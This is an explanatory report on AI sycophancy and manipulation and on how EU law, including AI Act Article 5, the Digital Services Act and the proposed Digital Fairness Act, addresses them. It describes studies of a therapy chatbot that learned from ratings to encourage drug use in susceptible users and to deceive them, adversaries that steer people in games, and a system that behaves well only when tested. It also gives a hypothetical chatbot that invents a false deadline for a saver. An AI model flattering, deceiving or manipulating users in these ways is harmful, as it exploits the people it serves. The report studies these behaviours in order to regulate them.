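AI researchers call a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its user "sycophancy". *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which 11 models protected users' self-image more than humans did, by an average of 45 percentage points. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models sided with the user whichever side the user took.

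Researchers disagree about how much AI flattery comes from training on people's preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves mathematically that such training increases flattery when flattering replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring replies. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that most flattery arises earlier, while a model learns to predict text and imitate example conversations, and that preference training plays a secondary role. It adds that the usual explanation blames users, although developers make the decisions and tend to benefit when flattered users stay longer.

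Both explanations could be right, because training on approval can strengthen a habit that a model already has. In the political setting of the simulated experiment, the chatbot agreed with users a great deal before the training and even more afterwards. If so, a company that stopped using thumbs-up ratings might still have a flattering chatbot. But earlier training is a much less plausible explanation for the therapy results, because that chatbot rarely encouraged harmful behaviour before it started learning from ratings.

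### Steering real people in simple games

The therapy chatbot learned to exploit simulated users. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested whether a trained system could steer real people. They first trained a neural network to imitate how people play a simple game. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the "adversary", to steer that imitation, because training it on humans would have taken far too long. The adversary then played against people online.

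| Game | Adversary's goal | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | Get people to pick one particular square | 157 | They picked it 70% of the time (50% would be an even split) |
| Reacting to shapes | Cause mistakes | 139 | 11.7 mistakes per person, against 9.5 with shapes in random order |
| Investing, selfish version | Earn as much as possible | 209 | It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random |
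| Investing, fair version | Equalise earnings | 155 | The gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with random repayments |

In the first game, people chose a square in each round and saw a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The adversary had to put exactly 25 smiling faces behind each square over the game. It placed those for its preferred square in rounds when the player would probably pick that square, and those for the other square in rounds when the player was unlikely to pick it. For example, some players tried the other square, saw a sad face and switched back, so the adversary put a smiling face there just after they left.

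In the second game, players had to press a key when they saw a common shape but not when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it put more of the rare ones near the end, when people tend to make mistakes. It had no information about the individual player, so it exploited a weakness that most people share.

The third game had ten rounds. In each, the player received 20 units of money and could pass some to the adversary. That amount tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. The selfish version was generous at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round.

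These results are good evidence that software can learn how to steer people by studying records of how other people behaved. An adversary trained on human data got the imitation of human players to pick its square 76% of the time, compared with only 58% for one trained on a standard learning algorithm instead. But the players had only pennies at stake, and the researchers gave the adversary its goal, whereas nobody told the therapy chatbot to manipulate anyone. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues have since proposed a way to audit systems for this kind of covert steering through rewards.

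### When a system changes what people want

The adversaries changed what the players chose, but the players presumably still wanted the smiling faces just as much. If a system can change what people want, their satisfaction is no longer good evidence that it served them.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating junk food and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request.

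In another example, an AI system can show Bob a conspiracy theory at each step. He scores the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. The total is zero after two steps and +100 after three. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. By his original preferences, the same three steps would score −300.

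One remedy is to score the system by Bob's original preferences throughout. But if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would then act to keep him one, even if he later began to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring a system when people's preferences can change, and find a flaw in each.

| What the score is based on | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
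| Preferences at the end | Ignores any objections people had before the system changed them |
| Preferences at the start | Can stop people from changing their minds |
| Preferences people would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them improve on those preferences |
| Preferences at each moment, with no influence on how they develop | May leave the system able to do almost nothing |
| Only the next moment | Can still reward clickbait |
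| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Only what all the person's possible selves prefer to no system | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

The second row is closest to standard training on human feedback, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a perfect answer exists, but they are cautiously optimistic because people, even without a theory of how to do it, manage to help friends whose wishes change.

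An earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), tested the fourth idea in a simulation. The researchers trained a recommender to maximise simulated users' engagement over a long period, and it pushed the users towards wanting much the same things. A recommender that optimised only for users' immediate reactions did this too, but less strongly. To estimate how preferences would develop without the recommender, the researchers estimated how they would change under random recommendations. Penalising the recommender for moving users away from that path reduced the unwanted changes while keeping some of the engagement.

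A real company could make a similar estimate from its records, but it would have to trust a model of how its users' tastes change. The simulation also doesn't show that real recommenders do this, and when the paper came out, nobody had measured how much unwanted influence they have on users' preferences.

### Incentive, intent and covertness

Nobody designed the therapy chatbot to manipulate people, so asking what its makers wanted doesn't help much in deciding whether it did. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) looks at the system instead, using three main concepts besides harm:

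- **Incentive:** the behaviour increases the score that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** it makes sense to describe the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't require a humanlike mind.
- **Covertness:** people are unaware of the specific ways in which the system is trying to change what they do, believe or want.

The therapy chatbot clearly had an incentive to give some patients bad advice, because the researchers had made those patients reward such advice. An outsider would need access to a commercial chatbot's training scores to establish that it had the same incentive.

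Intent is harder to judge. Williams and colleagues had the trained model write out private reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified its harmful advice as being for the patient's own good, and it was often willing to deceive the patient for that purpose. This may not be reliable evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it arrived at a reply, and the researchers suspect that the training had taught it to make excuses. The EU AI Act's ban partly avoids this difficulty by covering a practice's "objective" or its "effect". Franklin and colleagues think asking about intent is useful because it separates manipulation that happens by chance from a systematic pattern. An outsider can look for such a pattern without reading the model's reasoning.

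Franklin and colleagues consider covertness a useful but imperfect sign of manipulation. Each therapy patient saw only their own conversation, so they could tell that the chatbot was encouraging them but not that it would have given a more independent person the opposite advice. An auditor could find this out by sending the same message from users with different backgrounds, much as Williams and colleagues did. But an auditor who used a new account with no history would probably get the honest reply every time.

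## The EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation by AI systems, on online platforms and elsewhere. Article 5 applies to companies that sell, supply or use an AI system in the EU, so it can cover a writing tool, a companion app or a talking toy as well as a social network. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give chatbots as an example of what the ban covers beyond the rules for platforms. The ban applies only if a practice uses a technique or exploits a vulnerability that the Act names, and is likely to cause someone significant harm.

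The ban consists of two separate prohibitions. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Both have applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Commission published its guidelines two days later. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the law firm Paul, Weiss expects regulators and courts to find them persuasive (*European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*).

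### How the wording changed

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament voted for its own version in June 2023. The final text dates from 2024.

| | Commission's draft (2021) | Parliament's version (2023) | Final Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Techniques** | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Same as Parliament's |
| **Vulnerabilities** | Age, physical or mental disability | Any, including known or predicted personality traits, social or economic situation, age, and physical or mental ability | Age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation |
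| **Distorting behaviour** | Only on purpose | As an objective or an effect | As an objective or an effect |
| **Harm** | Physical or psychological | Significant | Significant |

The 2021 draft would have missed most persuasive chatbots because people can read every word a chatbot writes, so its persuasion isn't subliminal. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis, credits Parliament's amendments with extending the ban to manipulative and deceptive techniques, the exploitation of people's social and economic situations, and financial harm.

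Parliament's version included personality traits in its list of vulnerabilities, but the final Act does not. The list also changed from open, introduced by the word "including", to closed. Negotiators for Parliament, the Commission and the member states agreed on the text in private in December 2023. Neither the recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of the Act) nor the Commission's guidelines give a reason for dropping personality traits.

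The negotiators can't have thought personality too vague for any law, because they used the idea elsewhere in the same article. The ban on social scoring covers scores based on "known, inferred or predicted" personality characteristics, and another ban covers predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality traits. This is a guess, but they may have left personality off the list of vulnerabilities because everyone has one, whereas the European Commission describes the listed groups as people who generally have less capacity to recognise or resist manipulation.

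The change didn't leave people with exploitable personalities unprotected. Under the guidelines, a system that exploits some other vulnerability can still violate Article 5(1)(a), and one of the examples is a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data. However, a regulator would then have to prove more, including that the system used a prohibited technique. (Franklin and colleagues wanted the Act to protect psychological traits explicitly.)

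### Prohibited techniques

Subliminal techniques work without people being aware of them. The European Commission's examples include images that flash past too quickly to notice, speech masked by other sounds, and "misdirection", in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. That last description could also fit a lot of ordinary design, such as shop windows that draw attention to some products and away from others.

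Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to, or objectively aim to, influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. They typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances. For example, a system might play background sounds that make its users anxious. The technique can be open, because the Act also protects people who know they are being influenced but can't resist it. A chatbot that used guilt as openly as Mike did to stop Janice's holiday could therefore qualify.

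Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate its responses more highly when it uses them. The simulated therapy chatbot learned in the second way to encourage drug use in its most susceptible patients. The guidelines exempt manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the company has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. Applying this exemption to behaviour that training systematically rewards would be hard to justify.

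Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, with the aim or the effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. Examples include a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam, and a system that detects when it is being tested, behaves well, and then returns to its old behaviour afterwards. A chatbot's ordinary mistakes may not count as deceptive if the company has warned users about them, built in safeguards, and kept the system away from sensitive uses such as health.

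Telling users that they are talking to an AI makes deception less likely, but the Commission notes that people may still be misled, in which case the ban could apply. This is sensible, because labels and warnings made little difference in the experiments on shopping and autocomplete.

### Distorted behaviour and informed decisions

Using one of these techniques violates Article 5(1)(a) only if the technique has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. That means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and so leading them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.

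The objective can belong to the company that built the system, the company that uses it, or the system itself. If there was no such objective, a regulator can rely on the effect, without waiting for it to happen. Suppose a company builds a wellness chatbot to encourage healthy habits, but the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. In the European Commission's view, the company would violate the ban if it took no suitable precautions and could reasonably expect some users to follow this advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack.

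The guidelines set a high standard for an informed decision, requiring people to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their own behaviour. Most of the people who wrote with slanted autocomplete would have failed the last requirement, because they denied that it had affected their thinking. But many people who use an honest chatbot would fail it too, so this standard can't distinguish manipulation from ordinary influence without the other elements of the ban.

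Regulators normally have to ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group a system targets, an approach borrowed from consumer law. This works poorly for a chatbot that treats people differently. If it gives good advice to 98% of its users and dangerous advice to the other 2%, regulators who consider only the average user will miss the harm. The Commission therefore allows them to look at specific individuals when manipulation is highly personalised or harms particular vulnerable groups.

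Article 5 mentions behaviour but not beliefs, attitudes or preferences, though the guidelines add that a technique can also impair how people form opinions and beliefs. Their part on subliminal techniques makes a similar reference to values and opinions, which the Future of Privacy Forum considers highly subjective and hard to apply. The harm must still result from distorted behaviour, so a writing assistant that makes someone half a point more favourable to standardised tests would be outside the ban unless the person then did something harmful because of it.

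### Significant harm

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and it can fall on someone other than the user. According to the European Commission, harm is more likely to be significant if it is severe, long-lasting or irreversible, or if it affects many people or vulnerable people. Serious injuries count as significant, but bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't.

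This requirement probably excludes the persuasive e-book chatbot, however many shoppers it steered, since a bad choice cost them about $7. Companion apps are less clear. Under the guidelines, an app that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour could be illegal, but one that uses humanlike features only to be more engaging is not. A single plea that keeps someone chatting for 82 seconds looks like the second case, but a year of nightly pleas to a lonely user could become the first.

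It is unclear whether the ban covers a small harm to a great many people. The Commission counts the number of people affected as a factor but insists that the effects on individuals must always be "material and significant". The imaginary betting company's tailored emails would therefore seem to fall outside the ban if they cost every customer £1, but perhaps not if 1,000 of them bore the same total loss.

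The ban also requires a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from the behaviour to the harm. Companies aren't responsible for outside factors they couldn't reasonably foresee or control, such as depression caused by events in a user's personal life. A company that records signs of depression in a chatbot's memory would find it harder to make this argument.

### Age, disability, and social or economic situation

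Article 5(1)(b) is in one way easier to violate, because a regulator doesn't have to show a particular technique or an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The law assumes that the people it protects are already less able to defend themselves. But the system must exploit a vulnerability "due to" one of the listed characteristics, and distorted behaviour and significant harm are still required.

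**Age** covers children and older people. The European Commission's examples include an AI toy that rewards children for completing increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and a system that simulates human emotions so convincingly that children become unhealthily attached to it. A toy bear that says it will be lonely when a child stops playing could fall under the ban if the attachment seriously harmed the child.

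**Disability** means a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment that, together with other barriers, keeps someone from participating fully in society. For example, a therapy chatbot might exploit a user's mental disability to sell them expensive medical products.

**A specific social or economic situation** includes extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority. It can also include temporary circumstances such as unemployment, serious debt or migration status. The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it, though exploiting it might still violate Article 5(1)(a).

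These categories would cover only some gamblers. RTM sued in England, where the AI Act doesn't apply, but a similar customer in France might qualify because of debts, or because a long-lasting addiction counted as a disability. A solvent gambler whose addiction didn't count as a disability would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), even if the company's software had picked them out for the same reason.

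Companies often use data that merely correlates with poverty. The guidelines treat advertising predatory loans to people in low-income postcodes as exploitation, but not targeting people by their phone model or the size of their city, because these reveal too little about whether someone is in a vulnerable situation. A system that treats poor people worse because of biased training data isn't automatically exploitative either. It becomes exploitative if the company knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to do them significant harm, and doesn't correct it. This gives companies a slightly perverse incentive not to look closely at whom their systems affect.

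### What counts as lawful persuasion

The Act doesn't ban persuasion, and under its recitals, common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising aren't manipulative in themselves. The European Commission describes persuasion as open influence in which people get accurate information, are told the system's aims, and can evaluate what they hear. Persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason.

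In many of the guidelines' examples, whether a practice is allowed depends on whether people know about it. A company may analyse customers' emotions to improve its support if the customers know about it, and an app may teach a language with subliminal techniques if its users understand this and freely agree to it. But a company that secretly infers customers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy is manipulating them. Rosenberg's imaginary coffeehouse scene, in which a couple talk about a car while sensors track a man's attention, would also count as manipulation.

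Much commercial influence meets neither the Commission's definition of lawful persuasion nor the conditions of the ban. A shopping assistant with a hidden sales goal isn't engaged in persuasion in this sense, because it doesn't disclose its aim. It may still comply with Article 5, because buying a slightly worse novel isn't a significant harm. The guidelines also include a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, which is legal because the benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort. Article 5 therefore doesn't ban manipulation that does little harm, and leaves it to other laws, such as consumer law.

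### An anxious saver and a risky fund

Anna is 45, has a steady job and no debts, and has saved €25,000. She tells an investment firm's chatbot that she lies awake worrying that she will never be able to retire. The firm has instructed the chatbot to promote a volatile fund that earns it higher fees. The chatbot tells her that cautious savers like her usually end up poor, and falsely claims that the fund closes to new investors tonight. It doesn't mention that the fund can lose 25% in a bad year. Anna moves €20,000 into it.

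The false deadline is a deceptive technique. Playing on Anna's fear of poverty is probably manipulative, since she had just told the chatbot about it. The firm's instruction makes it fairly easy to show an objective, especially if it told the chatbot to use customers' worries. The European Commission gives the similar example of a chatbot that uses advertisements to exploit users' emotional dependency or other vulnerabilities and push them into harmful financial decisions.

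The technique is harder to establish if the chatbot tells no lies and never mentions her fears. It might describe the fund's successes at length and its losses briefly. The law could then treat this chatbot quite differently from the first, even though Akbulut and colleagues found that a hidden goal alone was nearly as persuasive in finance as one combined with manipulative tactics.

Anna's decision was impaired because she didn't know how much the fund could lose and thought she had only a few hours to decide. No one can know for certain whether she would have invested anyway, but the regulator needs only good evidence that the chatbot is likely to cause such decisions. The regulator could compare the firm's customers before and after the instruction to promote the fund or, better, test the chatbot with and without the instruction on randomly assigned volunteers.

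Harm may be the most difficult element. If the fund has a bad year, Anna loses €5,000, a fifth of her savings. This could well be significant, particularly if she sells in a panic and never recovers the money. But the fund could also rise by 25%, in which case the manipulation would have left her better off. The ban covers harm that is reasonably likely as well as harm that has happened, so the firm could be in breach even if the fund rose. A regulator would have to decide whether putting most of someone's savings into a risky but lawful investment makes significant harm likely. The case would be much easier if the product were fraudulent.

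Article 5(1)(b) probably wouldn't help Anna, because ordinary anxiety isn't a vulnerability due to age, disability, or a social or economic situation. It might help if she had a long-term anxiety disorder or serious debts, or if she were 85 and the chatbot exploited her declining memory. Under Parliament's 2023 version, a known or predicted tendency to worry could have been enough to make her legally vulnerable. The regulator wouldn't then have had to prove deception or a manipulative technique, but would still have had to show that the chatbot distorted her behaviour and was likely to do her significant harm.

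### Is the ban too narrow?

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban has a high threshold and that some of its elements are highly subjective. It compares "significant harm" with the broader test of a "significant effect" in EU data protection law. Automated profiling for political ads, for example, could have a significant effect on citizens without doing them significant harm.

Proving a violation also requires evidence that outsiders seldom have. Researchers can run randomised experiments, but a regulator starts with complaints, which come only from people who notice the influence. Those people, like Anna, can't see what the chatbot told anyone else.

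There are good reasons for a high threshold, though. The Commission argues that the prohibitions should be read narrowly because they interfere most with people's freedoms and carry the Act's highest fines. Without a requirement of significant harm, even a slightly exaggerated sales pitch could expose a company to a fine of up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. Companies might then restrict their chatbots so much that they couldn't help with anything that involves persuasion, including helping someone to stop smoking. Consumer law, which has no such threshold, still regulates less serious manipulation.

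The closed list of vulnerabilities is harder to justify than the harm requirement. If a practice is likely to cause someone significant harm by exploiting their loneliness, it seems odd for the law to require more proof than if it exploited their debts. The best defence of the list is that Article 5(1)(b) requires no particular technique. With an open list, almost any advertisement that appealed to someone's weaknesses and harmed them could be illegal, and companies would struggle to know in advance which weaknesses counted. Adding a few well-defined vulnerabilities to the closed list would avoid most of this problem. But personality traits would be difficult to add because language models infer them poorly from ordinary conversations.

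### Fines, regulators and the 2026 amendments

A company that violates Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Paul, Weiss, these penalties took effect on August 2, 2025. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a regulator, whether or not it affected them.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left both manipulation bans unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These took effect on December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The new bans require no proof of significant harm or distorted behaviour because they specify the prohibited material. Lawmakers can't easily do the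 same for manipulation, since a sentence that seriously harms one person may not harm another.

The amendments also changed who enforces the Act. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for systems, such as ChatGPT, that run on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider, and for AI systems within very large online platforms or search engines. Exceptions include products such as toys and some systems from financial institutions. National regulators handle most other systems. The ban applies to a chatbot whether or not it is part of a platform, but being part of one can change who investigates it.

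Anna's firm would answer to a national regulator if it had built its chatbot on another company's model. If the AI Office were responsible instead, it could inspect the firm's offices and records, and order the firm to provide access to the chatbot and explain how it works. These powers could partly solve the problem of evidence, because an instruction to promote one fund would be in the firm's own files. The Office can also accept a company's promise to change its behaviour, make the promise binding, and close the case.

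### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

Article 5 applies to AI systems, such as chatbots. The EU has a separate, voluntary code of practice for companies that develop the general-purpose models that these systems are built on. Under the code, published in July 2025, signatories must assess their most advanced models for four risks: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of human control over AI.

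The code covers manipulation on a large scale, or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It includes the distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, so it could apply to a model that is unusually good at changing political opinions, even if nobody has yet used it for that. But it would hardly apply to a firm that used an ordinary model to mislead a few hundred savers. Its legal force is also limited because, as the European Parliament and Council note, following such a code doesn't create a presumption that a company complies with the Act.

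## EU platform and consumer law, from the Digital Services Act to the Digital Fairness Act

The AI Act leaves it to other laws to regulate manipulation that does little harm. The Digital Services Act regulates online services that carry other people's content, and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive regulates how businesses treat consumers, both online and offline. Neither requires proof of significant harm. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, could still change the proposal substantially or fail to agree on it.

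### Article 25 and the definition of a platform

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A social network could break this rule by making it much harder to close an account than to open one.

To count as a platform, a service has to spread its users' content to the public, meaning a potentially unlimited number of people, so private messages don't count. The definition excludes services on which this is only a minor feature, such as a newspaper's website with a comments section. Article 25 also exempts most small companies.

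A chatbot that replies privately to one person doesn't fit this definition. The Act can still cover AI tools that are part of a service it already regulates, such as Grok on X and AI Overviews in Google Search. But Article 25 applies only to platforms, and the Act treats search engines as a separate category. Article 25 therefore doesn't cover AI Overviews, and it wouldn't cover a chatbot classed as a search engine either.

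Even on platforms, Article 25 often does not apply. It excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR covers, as *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains. Consumer law governs a misleading sales message on a marketplace, and data protection law governs a cookie banner that tricks people into sharing data. Article 25 therefore mainly covers manipulation that involves neither selling nor personal data, such as a confusing procedure for reporting illegal posts.

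### The older and wider rule

The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers far more settings. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the directive applies to what businesses do before, during and after a sale if they target consumers in the EU, even if they are based elsewhere. It can cover a shopping assistant, a companion app with a subscription, a talking toy and a door-to-door salesman.

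The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) bans some practices in all circumstances, including falsely telling consumers that an offer is about to end to rush their decision. This would greatly simplify the case of Anna, the anxious saver, because the chatbot's false deadline is illegal whether her fund rises or falls.

If a practice isn't on the list, regulators usually have to consider whether it is likely to distort the decisions of the "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. "Distort" means much the same here as in the AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that regulators don't have to prove that anyone changed their behaviour.

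The law's "average consumer" may be more alert than most real consumers, such as the people in the e-book shop who missed the persuasive chatbot's bias. A judge who imagines an observant shopper might assume the shopper would see through the sales pitch and not need protection from it. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) wants lawmakers to redefine the average consumer to reflect that anyone can be vulnerable online.

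### Whether credulity is a protected trait

The directive already makes an exception for some vulnerable people. It applies when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the business could reasonably have foreseen this. Regulators then judge the practice from the viewpoint of an average member of that group. For example, an advertisement for a miracle cure that might not fool most people could still be illegal if it was likely to fool people with a serious illness.

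Since 2005, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has protected consumers who are especially vulnerable because of their credulity, or readiness to believe things. The European Commission's older guidance on the directive applies the word to people who are, for whatever reason, especially open to a particular practice, a definition under which any consumer could qualify. Someone may be credulous about diet pills and very sceptical about used cars, for example. The guidance therefore doesn't treat credulity as a fixed part of someone's personality, although it resembles suggestibility, a psychological trait that researchers can measure.

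This reading makes the protection broader than a rule on traits would be, because nobody needs a personality test to qualify. It is narrower in other ways. Credulity covers a tendency to believe claims, but not a tendency to worry or to act on impulse. Anna might understand the fund's risks and still buy it in a panic, which wouldn't be credulity. The directive also protects identifiable groups, whereas a chatbot may find a different weakness in each user. And because it changes only the standard by which regulators judge a practice, it doesn't stop a company from working out who is credulous.

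A separate rule on aggressive practices comes closer to protecting people in temporary states of vulnerability. When deciding whether a business has put undue pressure on a consumer, regulators consider whether it knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment. A chatbot that used a user's bereavement to sell them life insurance could break this rule. However, the business must know about the circumstance, which may be hard to establish when no employee has read the conversation.

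### Influence that isn't commercial

The directive covers only practices connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product, so it does not apply to a campaign group that offers a free chatbot to win people over to universal basic income. The slanted autocomplete in the experiments on the death penalty and fracking would mostly fall outside it too. A company that sold such a tool as neutral might be misleading its customers about the product, but the breach would be the false description, not the change in anyone's opinions.

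The directive protects consumers' commercial decisions. If an AI shopping assistant gradually gave someone a taste for expensive clothes, a regulator could act on the misleading claims that led to particular purchases, but would struggle to address the change in taste.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The name "Digital Fairness Act" is a little misleading, because the proposal's full title refers to fair practices "in the offline and digital single market". In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) argue that "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation" would be a better name. The proposal would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive but keep its main rules, including those on misleading and aggressive practices, and add a chapter on digital practices. Breaking any rule in that chapter would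 automatically count as an unfair practice.

The change from a directive to a regulation matters mainly for enforcement. Each member state has to write a directive into its national law, whereas a regulation applies directly. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, and it wants to investigate the largest cross-border cases itself. It could then fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after the Act entered into force.

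The table shows the parts of the new chapter that bear most on AI systems.

| Subject | Proposed rule | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative interfaces (Article 10) | Bans online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and lists ten dark patterns that are always illegal | Commercial practices only |
| Personalised ads (Article 12) | Bans using profiles to target ads at minors, or using sensitive data such as health or religion to target anyone | The business must be reasonably certain that someone is a minor |
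| Personalised prices (Article 13) | Bans prices based on profiling that are reasonably likely to harm minors or vulnerable people | The business must be reasonably certain that someone is a minor or vulnerable |
| Addictive features (Article 17) | Requires an off switch for features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and some AI interactions | The features can be on by default |
| AI agents (Article 26) | Lets consumers choose which purchases they must confirm, and requires agents to disclose conflicts of interest | Only agents that can make contracts, and not in financial services |

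Article 10 borrows much of its wording from Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but applies to every business with an online interface. In commercial matters, other websites would therefore face similar rules to platforms. The dark patterns it lists include fake notifications, making it deliberately complicated to refuse something, and repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could add others without a new law.

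Sibony and colleagues welcome that power but think it should extend to the whole list of banned practices, not only the digital ones. Their objection matters more as AI systems are used beyond screens. Suppose an AI system uses an earpiece to feed a shop assistant lines tailored to each customer. The general rules on misleading and aggressive practices would still apply, but if the practice became common, the Commission couldn't simply add it to the list.

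It is less clear how well Article 10 applies to conversation. A chatbot's buttons and menus are clearly part of its interface, but a company might argue that the chatbot's sentences are content. The ban also covers how a business operates its interface, which supports a wider reading that includes those sentences. If the courts rejected that reading, regulators would have to rely on the general rules.

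### Companion apps and the off switch

The proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", the kind that consumer law protects. This helps the law cover companion apps, because a user who stays to hear "one more thing" may not buy anything. Pleas to stay might also fall under the listed practice of repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision. A single plea would hardly count as repeated, but many users in the farewell experiments had to say goodbye twice, and an app that pleaded both times would come much closer to qualifying.

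Article 17 takes a softer approach to features that encourage compulsive use. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the online rights association European Digital Rights, objects that Article 17 leaves people to protect themselves. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it could disrupt businesses and consumers' experience. Yet of the people who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation, 58% wanted such features to be off unless users chose them.

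That figure covers only people who already wanted regulation, so it is weak evidence of what most consumers would prefer. The objection is still a good one for AI companions, because people have to realise that a feature is affecting them and want it to stop before they will use an off switch. A lonely user may not want to switch off messages saying that the app will miss them. An off switch would suit someone who knows they watch too many videos at night and wants help to stop.

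Another risk is that companies will treat the switch as a defence. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether some Article 17 features might already be illegal under Article 10, even if people can turn them off, and wants lawmakers to settle this. It would be strange if an app could make its most manipulative messages lawful by adding a setting that few people open.

### Vulnerability and emotional states

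The proposal would also change the definition of a vulnerable group. It keeps age and credulity, replaces infirmity with disability, and adds misfortune or circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", a phrase from the existing rule on aggressive practices. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from someone's circumstances as well as from belonging to a category.

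Domínguez de Olazábal is more critical, and notes that financial pressure, exhaustion, distress and loneliness can all change how people respond to a sales pitch. A recently widowed man who can't think clearly would probably meet the new test, but a woman who is tired after a long shift probably wouldn't, even if a shopping app had learned that she spends most when she is tired. The test's wording is still wider than the AI Act's closed list, under which loneliness alone doesn't qualify.

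The proposal contains no general ban on exploiting emotional states. In May, the DSA Observatory (2026) had recommended stating explicitly that exploiting people's digital vulnerability breaches "professional diligence", the standard of care that consumer law expects of a business. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option had included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. Article 12 omits that ban and instead restricts the use of sensitive data to target ads. A record of someone's depression is health data, so a company couldn't use it for this purpose. A guess that someone is impulsive or bored would probably not count as sensitive data, although it might be just as useful to an advertiser.

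Article 13 protects vulnerable people only from harmful personalised prices, and only if the business is reasonably certain that they are vulnerable. Businesses don't have to collect more data to find out. This avoids forcing them to investigate their customers' mental health, which would be much worse for privacy than most personalised prices, but it also gives them a reason not to check. Models like Sky Betting's can also work without labelling anyone as vulnerable.

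### AI agents with divided loyalties

Article 26 covers software that can make contracts for people without their involvement, such as an agent that reorders groceries. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, people first using an agent would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some purchases (such as those above a certain price), or none. They could change this choice at any time, and they would keep their consumer rights even if the agent bought something without asking.

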